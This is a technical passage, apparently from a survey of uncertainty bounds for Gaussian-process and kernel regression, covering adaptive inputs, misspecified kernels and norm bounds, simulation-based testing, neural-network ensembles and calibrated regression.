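which pairs with μ_{n−1} and σ_{n−1} and assumes k(x, x) ≤ 1. Their inequality corresponds to λ slightly above 1, which is why the factor 1/√λ is missing. Anyone who inserts λ = 0.1 into this formula gets bounds that are too narrow. Definitions of γ_n also vary, and some papers leave out the factor ½.

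### What adaptive inputs cost

If someone fixes all the inputs before seeing any readings, a much simpler argument works at a single x. The weights h_i(x) are then constants, so Σ h_i(x) ε_i is sub-Gaussian with constant R‖h_n(x)‖, which is at most R σ_n(x)/√λ. Vakili, Scarlett and Javidi (2021), in *Open Problem*, cite the resulting factor,

B + (R/√λ) √( 2 log(2/δ) ),

which contains no information gain. For typical kernels, a grid extends this bound to all inputs, and the term under the root then grows only like d log n.

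This argument fails when the algorithm uses earlier readings to choose inputs. The weight on the first reading depends on where all the later readings were taken, and those choices may depend on the first reading's noise. For example, suppose f(0) = 0, the noise is normal and λ is negligible. An experimenter with 100 readings measures at x = 0 until the ordinary 95% interval for f(0) excludes zero, then takes the rest at inputs too far away to change that interval. After all 100 readings, the interval at x = 0 misses f(0) with probability 0.37, compared with 0.05 under a fixed plan, according to Armitage and colleagues' figures for repeated tests.

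The supermartingale handles this rule and any other. Its only requirement is that x_i is settled before ε_i occurs.

The information gain γ_n widens the bound. In high dimensions or with rough kernels, √γ_n can be much larger than √(d log n). Vakili and colleagues asked whether this extra width is necessary or results from a weakness in the proof. Specifically, they asked how slowly β_n can grow with n when inputs depend on earlier readings, and whether the width can shrink by a factor of about √γ_n. They expected that it could, with a term of order d log n replacing √γ_n.

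### Evidence on whether the factor can shrink

Lattimore (2023) later proved, in *A Lower Bound for Linear and Kernel Regression with Adaptive Covariates*, that the self-normalised bound cannot be improved in general for a continuous-time version of the problem. The original question, in which readings arrive one by one, remains formally open, but the result makes it unlikely that a better proof alone will remove √γ_n for every selection rule. Flynn and colleagues cite Lattimore on the difficulty of constructing such confidence sets and avoid them in their own analysis, which instead assumes a Gaussian process prior and uses chaining.

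Whitehouse and colleagues made progress without a new inequality, by choosing λ differently. At an input with many readings, the bound β_n σ_n is roughly

( B√λ + R √( 2γ_n + 2 log(1/δ) ) ) / √n.

Raising λ increases the first term but lowers γ_n, because it gives each reading less weight. For a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 in three dimensions, γ_n grows like √(n/λ), apart from logarithmic factors. The numerator then grows like n^(1/4) if λ is constant, but both of its terms grow like n^(1/6) if λ is proportional to n^(1/3). λ has to stay fixed during the run, so the designer sets it from the planned number of readings.

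This was enough to show that GP-UCB, the algorithm of Srinivas and colleagues that always measures where μ + βσ is highest, has average regret that goes to zero for Matérn kernels. Earlier analyses could not show this in general. Whitehouse and colleagues say their result "partially" resolves the open problem, since it establishes that the algorithm's average regret goes to zero but does not change how the confidence bound depends on γ_n.

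For smooth kernels, the same change can widen the bound. In the example with ten readings at x = 0, raising λ from 0.1 to 1 widens the bound there from ±0.62 to ±1.18. The log determinant was already small, so the increase in bias outweighs the reduction in the log determinant.

### Likelihood-ratio sets

A lower bound concerns the worst case, so a set that adapts to the data can still be smaller in many runs. Emmenegger, Mutný and Krause (2023), in *Likelihood Ratio Confidence Sets for Sequential Decision Making*, build such sets directly from the probability of the readings. Before each reading, some estimate of f, based only on earlier data, assigns a probability density to what will come. A candidate function g stays in the set as long as the running estimates have not beaten it by too much:

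(product of the densities under the running estimates) / (product of the densities under g) ≤ 1/δ.

When g = f, each new reading multiplies this ratio by a factor whose mean is 1, because a ratio of two densities averages to 1 when the reading is drawn from the density in the denominator. Ville's inequality then shows that f stays in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, no matter how good the estimates are or how the algorithm chose the inputs.

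With normal noise of variance R² and the posterior mean as the running estimate, the rule becomes a comparison of squared errors. The set keeps g if

Σ (y_i − g(x_i))² ≤ Σ (y_i − μ_{i−1}(x_i))² + 2R² log(1/δ).

In the example, the last term is 0.60. Better predictions lower the right-hand side and shrink the set, but early predictions are usually poor. If the first reading is 3 and the model predicted 0, the right-hand side grows by 9, which is fifteen times the last term, and this increase is permanent.

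Emmenegger and colleagues therefore give each reading a weight of R²/(R² + b²) on both sides of the comparison, where b is an upper limit on the bias of the prediction. For b = 3, the weight is 0.01. Coverage holds for any weights between 0 and 1 that do not depend on the reading itself. This weighting makes the method practical for RKHS functions. In one illustration, the bands were nearly as narrow as those from a common heuristic that has no guarantee.

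The method requires the full distribution of the noise, not just the constant R. The upper and lower bounds at each x are not a multiple of σ_n(x), so an algorithm has to compute them by optimising over the set. The worst-case size of the sets has no simple limit in general. Emmenegger and colleagues prove that it is nearly optimal for generalized linear models, which include linear regression with normal noise. The sets are always valid, but for RKHS functions the evidence that they are small is mainly experimental.

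### Returning to a grid

Teutsch and colleagues identify a weakness in the Cauchy–Schwarz step, which bounds the noise part by a multiple of σ_n(x). σ_n(x) is large wherever data are missing, even though missing data have little to do with noise. For example, after ten readings at x = 0, the noise contributes a standard deviation of only 0.06 to the prediction at x = 1, but the self-normalised bound allows 3.26 × 0.80 = 2.6 for it.

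They therefore apply a tail bound directly to the weighted sum Σ h_i(x) ε_i. This covers one input and one iteration, so they need a grid with M(τ_n) points and a union bound after all. The result is

|f(x) − μ_n(x)| ≤ B σ̃_n(x) + R‖h_n(x)‖ √( 2 log(4 M(τ_n) π_n/δ) ) + Δ_n,

where π_n = π²n²/6 as before and Δ_n covers the gaps between grid points. Unlike the earlier grid bound, it needs no separate Lipschitz constant for f, because the grid handles only the noise part.

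The table compares the bounds in the running example, with B = 3 and δ = 0.05. The grid covers the interval from 0 to 1 with τ = 10⁻⁶.

| Bound after ten readings at x = 0 | At x = 0 | At x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-normalised, β_n σ_n | ±0.62 | ±4.99 |
| Self-normalised, with B σ̃_n for the first part | ±0.35 | ±4.98 |
| Grid, Teutsch and colleagues | ±0.70 | ±2.79 |

The grid bound is much better than the self-normalised bound away from the data and slightly worse near them. At x = 1, the self-normalised bound adds nothing to the norm limit, which already keeps f(1) between −3 and 3.

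Much of the looseness at x = 1 comes from a careless use of Cauchy–Schwarz and can be removed without a grid. Let s_n²(x) be the variance that would remain at x if the readings had no noise. The noise cannot affect this variance, so the inequality still holds with √(σ_n² − s_n²) in place of σ_n in the noise term. In the example this gives ±0.35 at x = 0 and ±2.58 at x = 1, both tighter than the grid's bounds. The example is favourable to this method because all the readings are at one input and the log determinant is small. With readings spread over a large domain, the grid could give tighter bounds.

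### Bounded, heavy-tailed and correlated noise

The weighted sum makes it easy to change the noise assumption, since each type of noise has its own tail bound. For noise with a known maximum size and a smaller standard deviation, Teutsch and colleagues use Bernstein's inequality, whose main term depends on the standard deviation. Sub-exponential noise, which has heavier tails than normal noise, gets a similar bound. In both cases the factor still depends only on the logarithm of the number of grid points.

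If only the variance is known, they use Chebyshev's inequality, and the factor grows with the square root of the number of grid points. On the example grid, the factor is about 57,000 instead of 6.7. In this case, they recommend either a bound for single inputs or cutting off large readings, which requires a limit on the size of f.

Their treatment also covers correlated noise, given a matrix that limits how the errors vary together. Suppose the ten readings at x = 0 all share the same error, for instance because the sensor has an unknown offset. Averaging the readings does not reduce this error, so the standard deviation of the noise part at x = 0 is 0.31 instead of 0.10. The self-normalised bound does not apply here, because the errors after the first reading do not have mean zero given the past.

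Two other papers keep the self-normalised approach but relax its noise assumption. *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) proves a Bernstein-type self-normalised inequality that does not depend on the dimension of the function space. *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity* (2025) extends such inequalities to noise that is not sub-Gaussian.

### Measured comparisons

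Teutsch and colleagues compared the total width of the bounds over the domain, in one to three dimensions. They drew 1,000 inputs at random and repeated this 100 times, with bounded noise, B = 5 and δ = 0.001. With the squared-exponential kernel, their bound was narrower than Abbasi-Yadkori's in every setting, and the advantage grew with the dimension. With a linear kernel, where a few readings determine the whole function, their sub-Gaussian bound performed about as well as Abbasi-Yadkori's.

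The size of the advantage is uncertain because the formula they print for Abbasi-Yadkori's bound contains twice the log determinant derived above. If their program used that formula, it made the noise part of the competing bound up to 41% too wide.

They also tested a bound by Fiedler and colleagues, which applies Cauchy–Schwarz more crudely, multiplying ‖h_n(x)‖ by a limit on the length of the whole noise vector. For a single dataset and δ = 0.05, this multiplier is 5.2R after ten readings and 33R after 1,000. With few data, the bound was slightly narrower, by at most 7.5% in mean width, but it soon became wider as data were added.

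Teutsch and colleagues simulated a controller that had to keep a one-dimensional system within a safety limit for every function inside the bounds. They counted the starting states for which the controller could find a suitable action. Abbasi-Yadkori's bound gave the fewest. The bound of Fiedler and colleagues gave the most at first, by less than 1.1%, but the new bound gave the most as data accumulated.

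The differences were larger for chi-squared noise, which is sub-exponential. The new bound was more than 100 times narrower than an earlier one by Chowdhury and Gopalan for heavy tails. By the end, the controller succeeded from 71.6% of the states with the new bound and never succeeded with the earlier one. Part of the gap arises because the earlier bound assumes much less about the tails.

One step in the proof of the grid bound is flawed. To bound Δ_n, Teutsch and colleagues assume that no eigenvalue of (K_n + λI)⁻¹ exceeds 1, which can fail when λ is below 1. Multiplying the affected term by 1/λ fixes the proof. A finer grid compensates for the larger term and increases the bound only logarithmically.

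### Why fixed inputs matter

The most important restriction, stated in a footnote of the same paper, is that the inputs are deterministic. Teutsch and colleagues need this because their tail bound takes the weights h_i(x) as constants. Abbasi-Yadkori does not impose it, and neither do Chowdhury and Gopalan. The bound also holds for random inputs that are independent of the noise, as in the comparison of widths. But the theorem does not cover algorithms that choose the next input based on earlier readings. Safe Bayesian optimisation and regret analysis rely on such choices, yet the paper lists both as uses for bounds that hold at all times.

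The gap would be hard to close. The grid factor grows roughly like √(d log n), the rate Vakili and colleagues hoped for. A proof that this factor also holds for adaptive inputs would mean the answer to their question is yes, which Lattimore's result makes unlikely.

For a system with states and actions, the restriction applies even if the controller never learns. Each new state becomes part of the next input, so every input after the first contains earlier noise. The theorem applies if an engineer sets each state in advance, for example by resetting a test rig before each measurement. Data from an ordinary trajectory require the self-normalised bound or another that allows adaptive inputs.

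Learning in batches is a compromise when resets are possible or when the inputs can be chosen freely, as in a bandit problem. Vakili and colleagues describe an algorithm by Li and Scarlett that fixes all the inputs of a batch before taking its readings and restarts the model with each new batch. Within a batch, the inputs do not depend on that batch's noise, so the narrower bounds for fixed inputs are valid. The drawback is that each restart discards the readings from earlier batches.

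## When the constants or the model class are wrong

Every bound so far assumes a kernel with its length scale, a norm bound B or a prior, and the size of the noise. The length scale ℓ sets the distance over which function values stay similar. The squared-exponential kernel is exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)), and the earlier examples used ℓ = 1. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the formulas still give bounds, but the bounds are no longer guaranteed to hold with probability 1 − δ.

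### Errors in the noise level and the slope limit

In the Bayesian bounds, the formula for σ_n uses the noise variance λ. If the real noise has twice the assumed standard deviation, the standard deviation of the error close to well-measured inputs is about twice σ_n. A bound set at four reported standard deviations is then only about two true standard deviations wide, and the probability that the error exceeds it at a single such input rises from 0.00006 to about 0.046.

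The bound for functions of limited norm depends on the noise constant R instead, and it is loose enough that an error in R can go unnoticed. In the example with ten readings at x = 0, the bound at that point is ±0.62. If the noise is twice as large as assumed, ±0.62 is still about three standard deviations of the estimate's actual error.

Errors that all readings share do more damage, because they don't average out as more data shrink the bound. Suppose the only noise is a sensor offset that stays constant during each run and varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.32. After 10,000 readings at x = 0, the bound has shrunk to ±0.02 and misses f(0) in about 94% of runs. The 2026 bounds of Teutsch and colleagues allow heavier-tailed noise and known correlations, but the user must still supply the noise constants, the kernel and B.

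An error in the slope limit L_f matters little when the grid is very fine. But a function much steeper than typical draws from the prior can still violate the bound at the grid points, because the bound there assumes that f is a draw from the prior.

### Why a short length scale is safer than a long one

Suppose the true function is a bump of height 3 at x = 0.5, f(x) = 3 exp(−(x − 0.5)²/(2 × 0.2²)). Its norm is 3 under the kernel with ℓ = 0.2. We take ten readings at x = 0 and ten at x = 1, and f is 0.13 at both inputs. The table shows the bound at x = 0.5 for several length scales. It uses B = 3, λ = 0.1, R = √0.1 and δ = 0.05, and assumes the readings average exactly 0.13 at each input.

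| Length scale in the model | σ_n(0.5) | β_n | Bound on f(0.5) | Contains 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 6.90 | 0.01 ± 6.89 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 6.90 | 0.14 ± 4.13 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.19 | 6.84 | 0.14 ± 1.31 | No |
| 2 | 0.09 | 6.71 | 0.14 ± 0.57 | No |

With a long length scale, the readings at 0 and 1 strongly constrain the model's predictions between them. Raising B does not restore the guarantee, because the bump's norm is infinite under each of the three longer length scales. At ℓ = 0.5 the bound happens to contain f(0.5), but no theorem guarantees this.

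An error in the other direction, choosing too short a length scale, increases the norm by a limited factor. *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2019) uses a lemma to bound the increase. If a function has a finite norm under length scale ℓ, its norm under any shorter length scale ℓ′ is also finite and, in d dimensions, at most (ℓ/ℓ′)^(d/2) times as large. For example, a bump of height 3 with true length scale 1 has norm 3 under the correct kernel and 5.7 under ℓ′ = 0.2, where the lemma's upper bound is 6.7.

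A shorter length scale also makes the model less certain. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (Capone, Lederer and Hirche, 2021) proves that σ_n under ℓ is at most (ℓ/ℓ′)^(d/2) times σ_n under a shorter length scale ℓ′, and reports that the squared-exponential kernel seems not to need this factor. It does not need it, because the squared-exponential kernel with length scale ℓ′ is the product of the one with length scale ℓ and a third squared-exponential kernel. By Schur's product theorem, multiplying a covariance matrix entry by entry by a correlation matrix never lowers a conditional variance.

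Fiedler and colleagues go further and state that the bound holds "without change" if the model's length scale is too short. Their proof requires that the norm not grow when the length scale shrinks, but the example above shows that it can nearly double. The safe procedure is to multiply B by (ℓ/ℓ′)^(d/2) as well.

*Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2024) notes that this increase in B is "essentially 'for free'" in regret bounds for standard kernels. For the squared-exponential kernel, this is because the bound contains both B√γ_n and γ_n. The shorter length scale already multiplies γ_n by (ℓ/ℓ′)^d, and with the larger B, B√γ_n grows by the same factor. The bound is still larger than it would be with the correct length scale.

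In simulations by Fiedler and colleagues, the bounds held when the model's length scale was too short, but for some functions they failed more often than δ allows when it was too long. The simulations used 50 functions of norm 2 and repeated the learning 10,000 times for each, with 50 new readings each time. When the true length scale was 0.5 and the model used 0.2, the bounds contained the whole function in every run, although B stayed at 2. When the true length scale was 0.2 and the model used 0.5, two of the 50 functions violated the bound in more than 10% of runs at δ = 0.1, and six violated it in more than 1% of runs at δ = 0.01. The scaling factor was also lower with this wrong kernel, 3.88 instead of 4.20 at δ = 0.1, so the bounds were narrower when they needed to be wider.

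The same asymmetry applies to the type of kernel. Lederer and colleagues object to norm-based bounds partly because a smoother kernel has a smaller function space, so the bound covers fewer functions. For instance, a function with a sharp corner has an infinite norm under every squared-exponential kernel.

### Why finite data cannot certify B

A finite set of readings can show that the norm bound B is too small, since large changes between nearby inputs require a large norm, but it cannot show that B is large enough.

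For the squared-exponential and Matérn kernels, given any finite set of measured inputs, one further input z and any number h, the function space contains a function b that is zero at every measured input and equals h at z. The norm of b is at least |h|/s_n(z), where s_n(z) is the posterior standard deviation at z if the readings had no noise. For any function f in the space, f and f + b agree at every measured input, so they give every possible set of readings the same probability, but the norm of f + b grows without limit as h grows.

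A low bump can also have a large norm if it is narrow. With readings only at x = 0, a function that is 0 there and 1 at z has a norm of at least 10 if z = 0.1, and at least 100 if z = 0.01.

Now suppose a procedure could compute from the readings an upper bound on the norm of f that held with probability 0.95, whatever f is. It would return the same bounds with the same probabilities for f + b, so these would also have to hold for the norm of f + b for every h, which only an infinite bound can do. If an algorithm chooses the inputs as it learns, the bump can be placed where the algorithm is very unlikely to measure. The squared-exponential space contains no bump that is exactly zero outside a small interval, but it contains functions arbitrarily close to such a bump, and adding one of these hardly changes the readings.

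The function in the table shows that an error in B can be indistinguishable from an error in the kernel. The values 0.13, 3 and 0.13 at the inputs 0, 0.5 and 1 fit a function with length scale 0.2 and norm 3, but also one with length scale 1 and norm 16.4. If someone uses ℓ = 1 and B = 3, either the kernel or B is wrong, and the readings at 0 and 1 are not enough to detect either error.

Fitting the length scale to the data can make the model miss the bump completely. When the readings average 0.13 at each input, the marginal likelihood is highest for an infinite length scale, which describes a constant function. The readings are about seven times as probable under that length scale as under the correct ℓ = 0.2. With the infinite length scale, the standard deviation at x = 0.5 is 0.07, and f(0.5) lies about 40 standard deviations from the mean.

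Berkenkamp and colleagues show the same failure with a function that is almost linear except for one bump, which contains the maximum. They averaged over the posterior distribution of the length scale instead of choosing a single best value, and the intervals still missed the function. Draws from a stationary Gaussian process vary at a similar rate everywhere, so data from the smooth part lead the model to predict that the rest is smooth too. The search algorithm then stayed at a local maximum and never measured near the bump.

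Protection against hidden bumps therefore has to come from knowledge about the system, such as the physics of a motor. Fiedler and colleagues leave it to future work to convert such knowledge into a norm bound. In their tutorial example, they know the norm is 2 and set B = 3 to leave a safety margin.

### Allowing for a slightly wrong kernel

One remedy assumes that the true kernel is close to the model's. Fiedler and colleagues suppose that f has a norm of at most B under an unknown kernel whose values differ from the model's by at most ε̃ at every pair of inputs. They compare f with the posterior mean that the true kernel would give, then limit the distance between that mean and the model's. The resulting bound is

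β̃_n √( σ_n²(x) + S_n²(x) ) + C_n(x) ‖y_n‖,

where β̃_n is the scaling factor for a larger noise setting, λ + nε̃, S_n corrects the standard deviation and C_n(x)‖y_n‖ limits the difference between the means.

In their simulations with the overly long length scale, this bound contained all 50 functions in every run. The authors acknowledge "some conservatism", but the bound is uninformative because its average width was about 95, while a function of norm 2 always stays between −2 and 2 under this kernel.

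The bound stays wide even if the two kernels are identical, because C_n(x) does not go to zero when ε̃ does. In the example with ten readings at x = 0 that average 1, C_n(0)‖y_n‖ is at least 200. The cause is a step that bounds the difference between two inverse matrices by the sum of their sizes. Since P⁻¹ − Q⁻¹ = P⁻¹(Q − P)Q⁻¹, the difference is at most nε̃/λ². With this correction, the last term of the bound falls to about 0.1 for ε̃ = 0.00001, but it is about 11 for ε̃ = 0.001. Kernels with length scales of 0.2 and 0.5 differ by up to 0.59, and for an error of that size even the corrected bound is too wide to be useful.

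### Shrinking the length scale over time

Berkenkamp and colleagues avoid having to know ℓ and B by enlarging the function class throughout the run. In iteration n their algorithm uses

ℓ_n = ℓ_0/g(n) and B_n = b(n) g(n)^d B_0,

where g and b start at 1 and grow without limit. The factor g(n)^d more than makes up for the growth of the norm. At some iteration n*, the class becomes large enough to contain f, and it contains f from then on.

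The bounds are meant to hold jointly from n* onwards, but n* is unknown and nothing is guaranteed before it. If g(n) = log n, n* is at least 149 when the initial length scale is five times too long, and at least 22,027 when it is ten times too long. Faster growth of g reduces n* but widens the bounds, since γ_n for the squared-exponential kernel grows by a factor of up to g(n)^d. The practical versions of the algorithm therefore adjust the growth of g to an estimate of the regret so far.

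The proof also has a gap, because it reuses the self-normalised inequality, which averages over one fixed Gaussian process, even though the kernel now changes during the run. If the designer sets the schedule in advance, assigning iteration n a failure probability of δ/π_n closes the gap and adds only 2 log π_n under the square root. If the data influence the schedule, the failure probability must be split across every kernel the algorithm might choose.

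Berkenkamp and colleagues measured regret but not coverage. On the function with the bump, their algorithm found the maximum in ten random initialisations, while the version that averaged over length scales got stuck. But they used theoretical scaling factors for their algorithm and the narrower intervals common in practice for the other, so part of the advantage may come from wider bounds. The approach suits optimisation, where a wrong bound early in the run only adds some regret. Capone and colleagues point out that it does not suit safety-critical uses, where the bounds must be right from the start.

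### Covering a range of length scales

Capone and colleagues treat the length scale as random. They assume that nature draws it from a known prior and then draws f from the Gaussian process with that length scale. From the data they compute the posterior distribution of the length scale and choose a range from ℓ′ to ℓ″ that contains it with probability at least 1 − δ. In one dimension, with ρ as the failure probability of the bound for a known length scale, their result is

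|f(x) − μ_n(x)| ≤ √(ℓ″/ℓ′) ( β + 2‖y_n‖/√λ ) σ′_n(x) for all x,

with probability at least (1 − δ)(1 − ρ). Here μ_n can use any length scale in the range, σ′_n uses the shortest, and β is the largest factor that any length scale in the range needs.

The term with ‖y_n‖ allows for the difference between the posterior means. It makes the bound very wide, because noise alone makes ‖y_n‖ grow like √(nλ), so the multiplier grows at least like 2√n. At an input measured repeatedly, this growth cancels the decrease in σ′_n, and with λ = 0.1 the bound never falls much below ±0.63. A tighter alternative is to compute the usual interval for every length scale in the range and take their union. If the true length scale is in the range, the union includes its interval, so the same probability applies.

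They call the theorem's multiplier very high and did not use it in their experiments. They set β̄, the square of the multiplier, to 2 for every method, so each interval extended 1.41 standard deviations on either side. The results therefore test the choice of σ′_n rather than the bound. The table shows the average share of held-out outcomes that fell outside the interval.

| Dataset and number of training points | Shortest length scale in range | Single fitted length scale | Average over length scales |
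|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices, 50 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Boston house prices, 450 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Wine quality, 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Sarcos robot arm, 850 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Sarcos robot arm, 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.97 | not computed |

The fitted length scale did very badly on the robot arm, and the shortest length scale in the range removed most of the misses. But the miss rates are shares of individual points, so even a rate of 0.01 means that the bounds did not hold jointly for all inputs, unless noise in the held-out outcomes caused the misses.

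The method does not solve the hidden bump problem either. A function that is smooth except at the bump is improbable under every stationary prior, and readings from its smooth part shift the whole range of length scales towards longer values.

### Confidence sets that allow a wrong prior

Neiswanger and Ramdas (2020), in *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes*, keep the prior as a tool for computing the bounds but don't assume that it is correct. Let L_n(g) be the probability density of the readings if g were the true function. For a candidate f, they compute

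R_n(f) = average of L_n(g)/L_n(f) over functions g drawn from the prior,

and keep f in the confidence set as long as R_n(f) is below 1/δ. As with the likelihood-ratio sets of Emmenegger and colleagues, Ville's inequality keeps the true function in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the prior.

With normal noise of variance λ, the average has a closed form, and the rule keeps f if

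Σ (y_i − f(x_i))²/λ < y_nᵀ(K_n + λI)⁻¹y_n + log det(I + K_n/λ) + 2 log(1/δ).

Readings that are improbable under the prior make the first term on the right large, which widens the set. For ten readings at x = 0 that average 1, the set includes functions whose value at 0 differs from that average by up to 0.34. If the readings average 10, which is extremely improbable under the prior, the difference can be up to 1.05. In both cases σ_n(0) is 0.10.

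However, the rule restricts f only at the measured inputs. To bound f at other inputs, the user must specify a class of functions that contains it, for example through a norm bound or a Lipschitz constant. A wrong prior then only widens the bounds, but a wrong class can still invalidate them. The method also needs the correct noise distribution. The paper's illustration follows one function over 60 readings under a wrong prior. The ordinary posterior band is overconfident after three readings and stays that way, while the paper's band starts very wide and then narrows. Because the illustration uses only one function, it does not measure how often the method's bounds hold.

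### Estimating the norm from data

Two related papers estimate B during the run. *PACSBO* (2024) trains a neural network to predict the norm of f and checks the prediction against random functions that pass through the sampled values. Its guarantee assumes that the norms of these functions overestimate the norm of f on average.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) also generates random functions and computes their norms. It sets B from the larger norms, using a theorem on how many samples one may discard. The central assumption is that, given the data, the norm of f and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. If so, the norm of f is equally likely to take any rank among them. For example, it exceeds the largest of 19 random norms with probability 1/20.

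This result is consistent with the bump argument because the assumption excludes the bump. If f has a narrow bump that the random functions lack, its norm is not a draw from the distribution of their norms, and this cannot be detected from the readings. The estimate still improves on a guess because it can rise when the readings require a larger norm, but its validity depends on how the designer generates the random functions.

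### Testing by simulation

When f is known, as in a simulator, one can test joint calibration directly. Each trial is a complete learning run in which the tester draws new noise, lets the algorithm choose its inputs, and checks the bound at every point of a fine grid after every update. The trial fails if any check fails. Checks within a run are not separate trials, because they share the same data.

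If the failure probability is at least δ, the chance that N independent runs all succeed is at most (1 − δ)^N. For N successful runs to show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below δ, this bound must be at most 0.05, so N must be at least log(0.05)/log(1 − δ), or roughly 3/δ.

| Failure probability δ | Runs needed, all without a violation |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 299 |
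| 0.001 | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 |

Fiedler and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations per function, which by this standard can support δ = 0.001 for an individual function but not 0.0001, the smallest value they tested.

A bound that fails in 4% of runs satisfies δ = 0.05 but has only a 9% chance of passing the test, which requires 59 runs without a violation. Allowing one violation takes 93 runs, and the tester must decide this beforehand, because adding runs until the result looks good is another case of repeated testing. Similarly, anyone who uses simulations to choose a scaling factor should test it on new runs.

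The choice of test functions matters as much as the number of runs. For a Bayesian bound, the tester can draw a new f from the prior in each run. A frequentist bound has to hold for every function in the class, and 59 runs with one function provide no evidence about the others. When Fiedler and colleagues generated functions as random sums of kernel bumps, they found no violations even with the overly long length scale. They found violations only when they used a different set of basis functions to build functions that turned more sharply at the same norm.

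If the inputs are fixed in advance, a tester can construct the hardest function for a given x, which is k(·, x) − Σ h_i(x) k(·, x_i) scaled to norm B. Without noise, the model's error on this function at x reaches the limit B σ̃_n(x).

Simulation also can't show that the real system meets the assumptions. In a control example, Fiedler and colleagues replaced a standard friction curve with a random function from a known function space, so the kernel and the norm were correct by construction. The example shows only what the bound achieves when its assumptions hold.

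### What held-out data can show

On a real system f is unknown, but readings held out from training can still refute the joint condition. If the condition holds, a new reading differs from μ_n(x) by at most β_n σ_n(x) plus the size of the noise. Normal noise exceeds four standard deviations with probability about 0.00006, so the chance that this happens in at least one of 100 new readings is at most about 0.006. A reading outside the bound by more than four noise standard deviations is therefore strong evidence that the bound has failed.

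The condition can fail even when this check passes. Noise can mask small violations, and the readings cover only some of the inputs. If 1,000 random inputs show no violation, the bound may still fail on 0.3% of the domain. In a six-dimensional cube, a region one-tenth as wide as the cube in each direction fills a millionth of the volume, and 1,000 random inputs miss it with probability 0.999.

Held-out data from one run also show only one outcome of the noise. Even if someone could verify the bound at every input and iteration of that run, that would be a single trial. At 95% confidence, one successful trial rules out only failure probabilities above 0.95.

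## Neural networks, recalibration and conformal methods

The bounds for Gaussian processes follow from a kernel and an assumption about f. Researchers who use neural networks usually have neither, so they estimate uncertainty from the spread of several networks' predictions and sometimes adjust it with held-out data.

### Means and deviations from an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights. In a probabilistic ensemble, network k returns a mean m_k(x) and a noise variance v_k(x). With K networks, the model's mean and epistemic variance are

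μ_n(x) = (1/K) Σ m_k(x)

σ_n²(x) = (1/(K − 1)) Σ (m_k(x) − μ_n(x))²

and the average of the v_k(x) estimates the noise variance. If five networks predict 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, then μ_n is 1.1 and σ_n is 0.16. In a deterministic ensemble, each network returns only one number. Curi and colleagues note that such ensembles do not represent the noise correctly.

This procedure does not ensure that σ_n bounds the error. Training fits each network to the measured outcomes, and the loss has no term for inputs without data, so the spread at those inputs depends on the starting weights, the architecture and the length of training. Networks of the same design may well extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

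The spread can also be too small at the data points. In the earlier example of ten readings at x = 0 with noise variance 0.1, five flexible networks that fit the readings as well as possible all predict the average reading, so σ_n(0) is zero. But the error in that average has standard deviation 0.10, which the Gaussian process gives correctly. Training each network on a different random resample of the readings restores roughly the right spread at x = 0, but it does not correct errors that the networks share at other inputs.

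Even an ideal ensemble of five needs a large scaling factor. Suppose at each input, f(x) and the five predictions are independent draws from one normal distribution. Then f(x) lies outside the range of the five predictions in a third of cases, because each of the six values is equally likely to be the highest or the lowest. f(x) lies more than two σ_n from μ_n with probability 0.14, compared with 0.046 for a known standard deviation, because five predictions give only a rough estimate of the spread. For 1,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, the union bound requires a factor of 20 instead of 4.06. A larger ensemble would lower this factor, but would not help if all members agree on a wrong value.

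### Recalibration step by step

The usual remedy comes from Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*. Their method works with any model that returns a probability distribution for the outcome y. Write F_x(y) for the probability that the model gives to outcomes of at most y at input x. The method needs a calibration set of pairs (x_i, y_i) and has four steps:

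1. For each pair, compute the level p_i = F_{x_i}(y_i).
2. For each level p, compute the share of the p_i that are at most p.
3. Fit an increasing function R that turns levels into these shares.
4. For new inputs, replace F_x(y) with R(F_x(y)).

For the third step, they recommend isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting function that never decreases. Here is an example with five pairs and normal forecasts.

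| Predicted mean | Predicted deviation | Outcome | Level p_i | Share of levels up to p_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.006 | 0.2 |
| 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.159 | 0.4 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.618 | 0.6 |
| 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.7 | 0.919 | 0.8 |
| 4.0 | 0.5 | 5.4 | 0.997 | 1.0 |

If the model predicts a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 for a new input, it gives the interval from 7.5 to 11.4 a probability of 0.919 − 0.006 = 0.91. After recalibration, the same interval has a probability of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the original model was overconfident. In an example from the paper, 80 of 100 outcomes fall below the model's 95% quantile, and the method relabels that quantile as the 80% quantile.

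The function R depends only on the level, not on the input. For normal forecasts, a recalibrated interval therefore runs from μ(x) + aσ(x) to μ(x) + bσ(x), with the same a and b at every x. Recalibration thus scales each side of the interval by its own factor, chosen from data. If σ(x) is zero, the interval has zero width both before and after recalibration. Adding the noise variance to σ² gives the interval some width, but that width contains no information about the shared error.

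The example also shows a problem in the tails. Based on just five data points, the recalibrated model gives zero probability to outcomes more than 2.8 standard deviations above the mean, because R equals 1 from level 0.997 upwards.

### What recalibration proves

If the calibration pairs and all future pairs are independent draws from one distribution, then with unlimited calibration data R(p) becomes the true probability that the level F_X(Y) is at most p. If the levels also have a continuous distribution, R(F_X(Y)) is uniform between 0 and 1, so the outcome falls below the recalibrated p-quantile with probability p. This property is called frequency calibration, and it holds on average over inputs from the same distribution.

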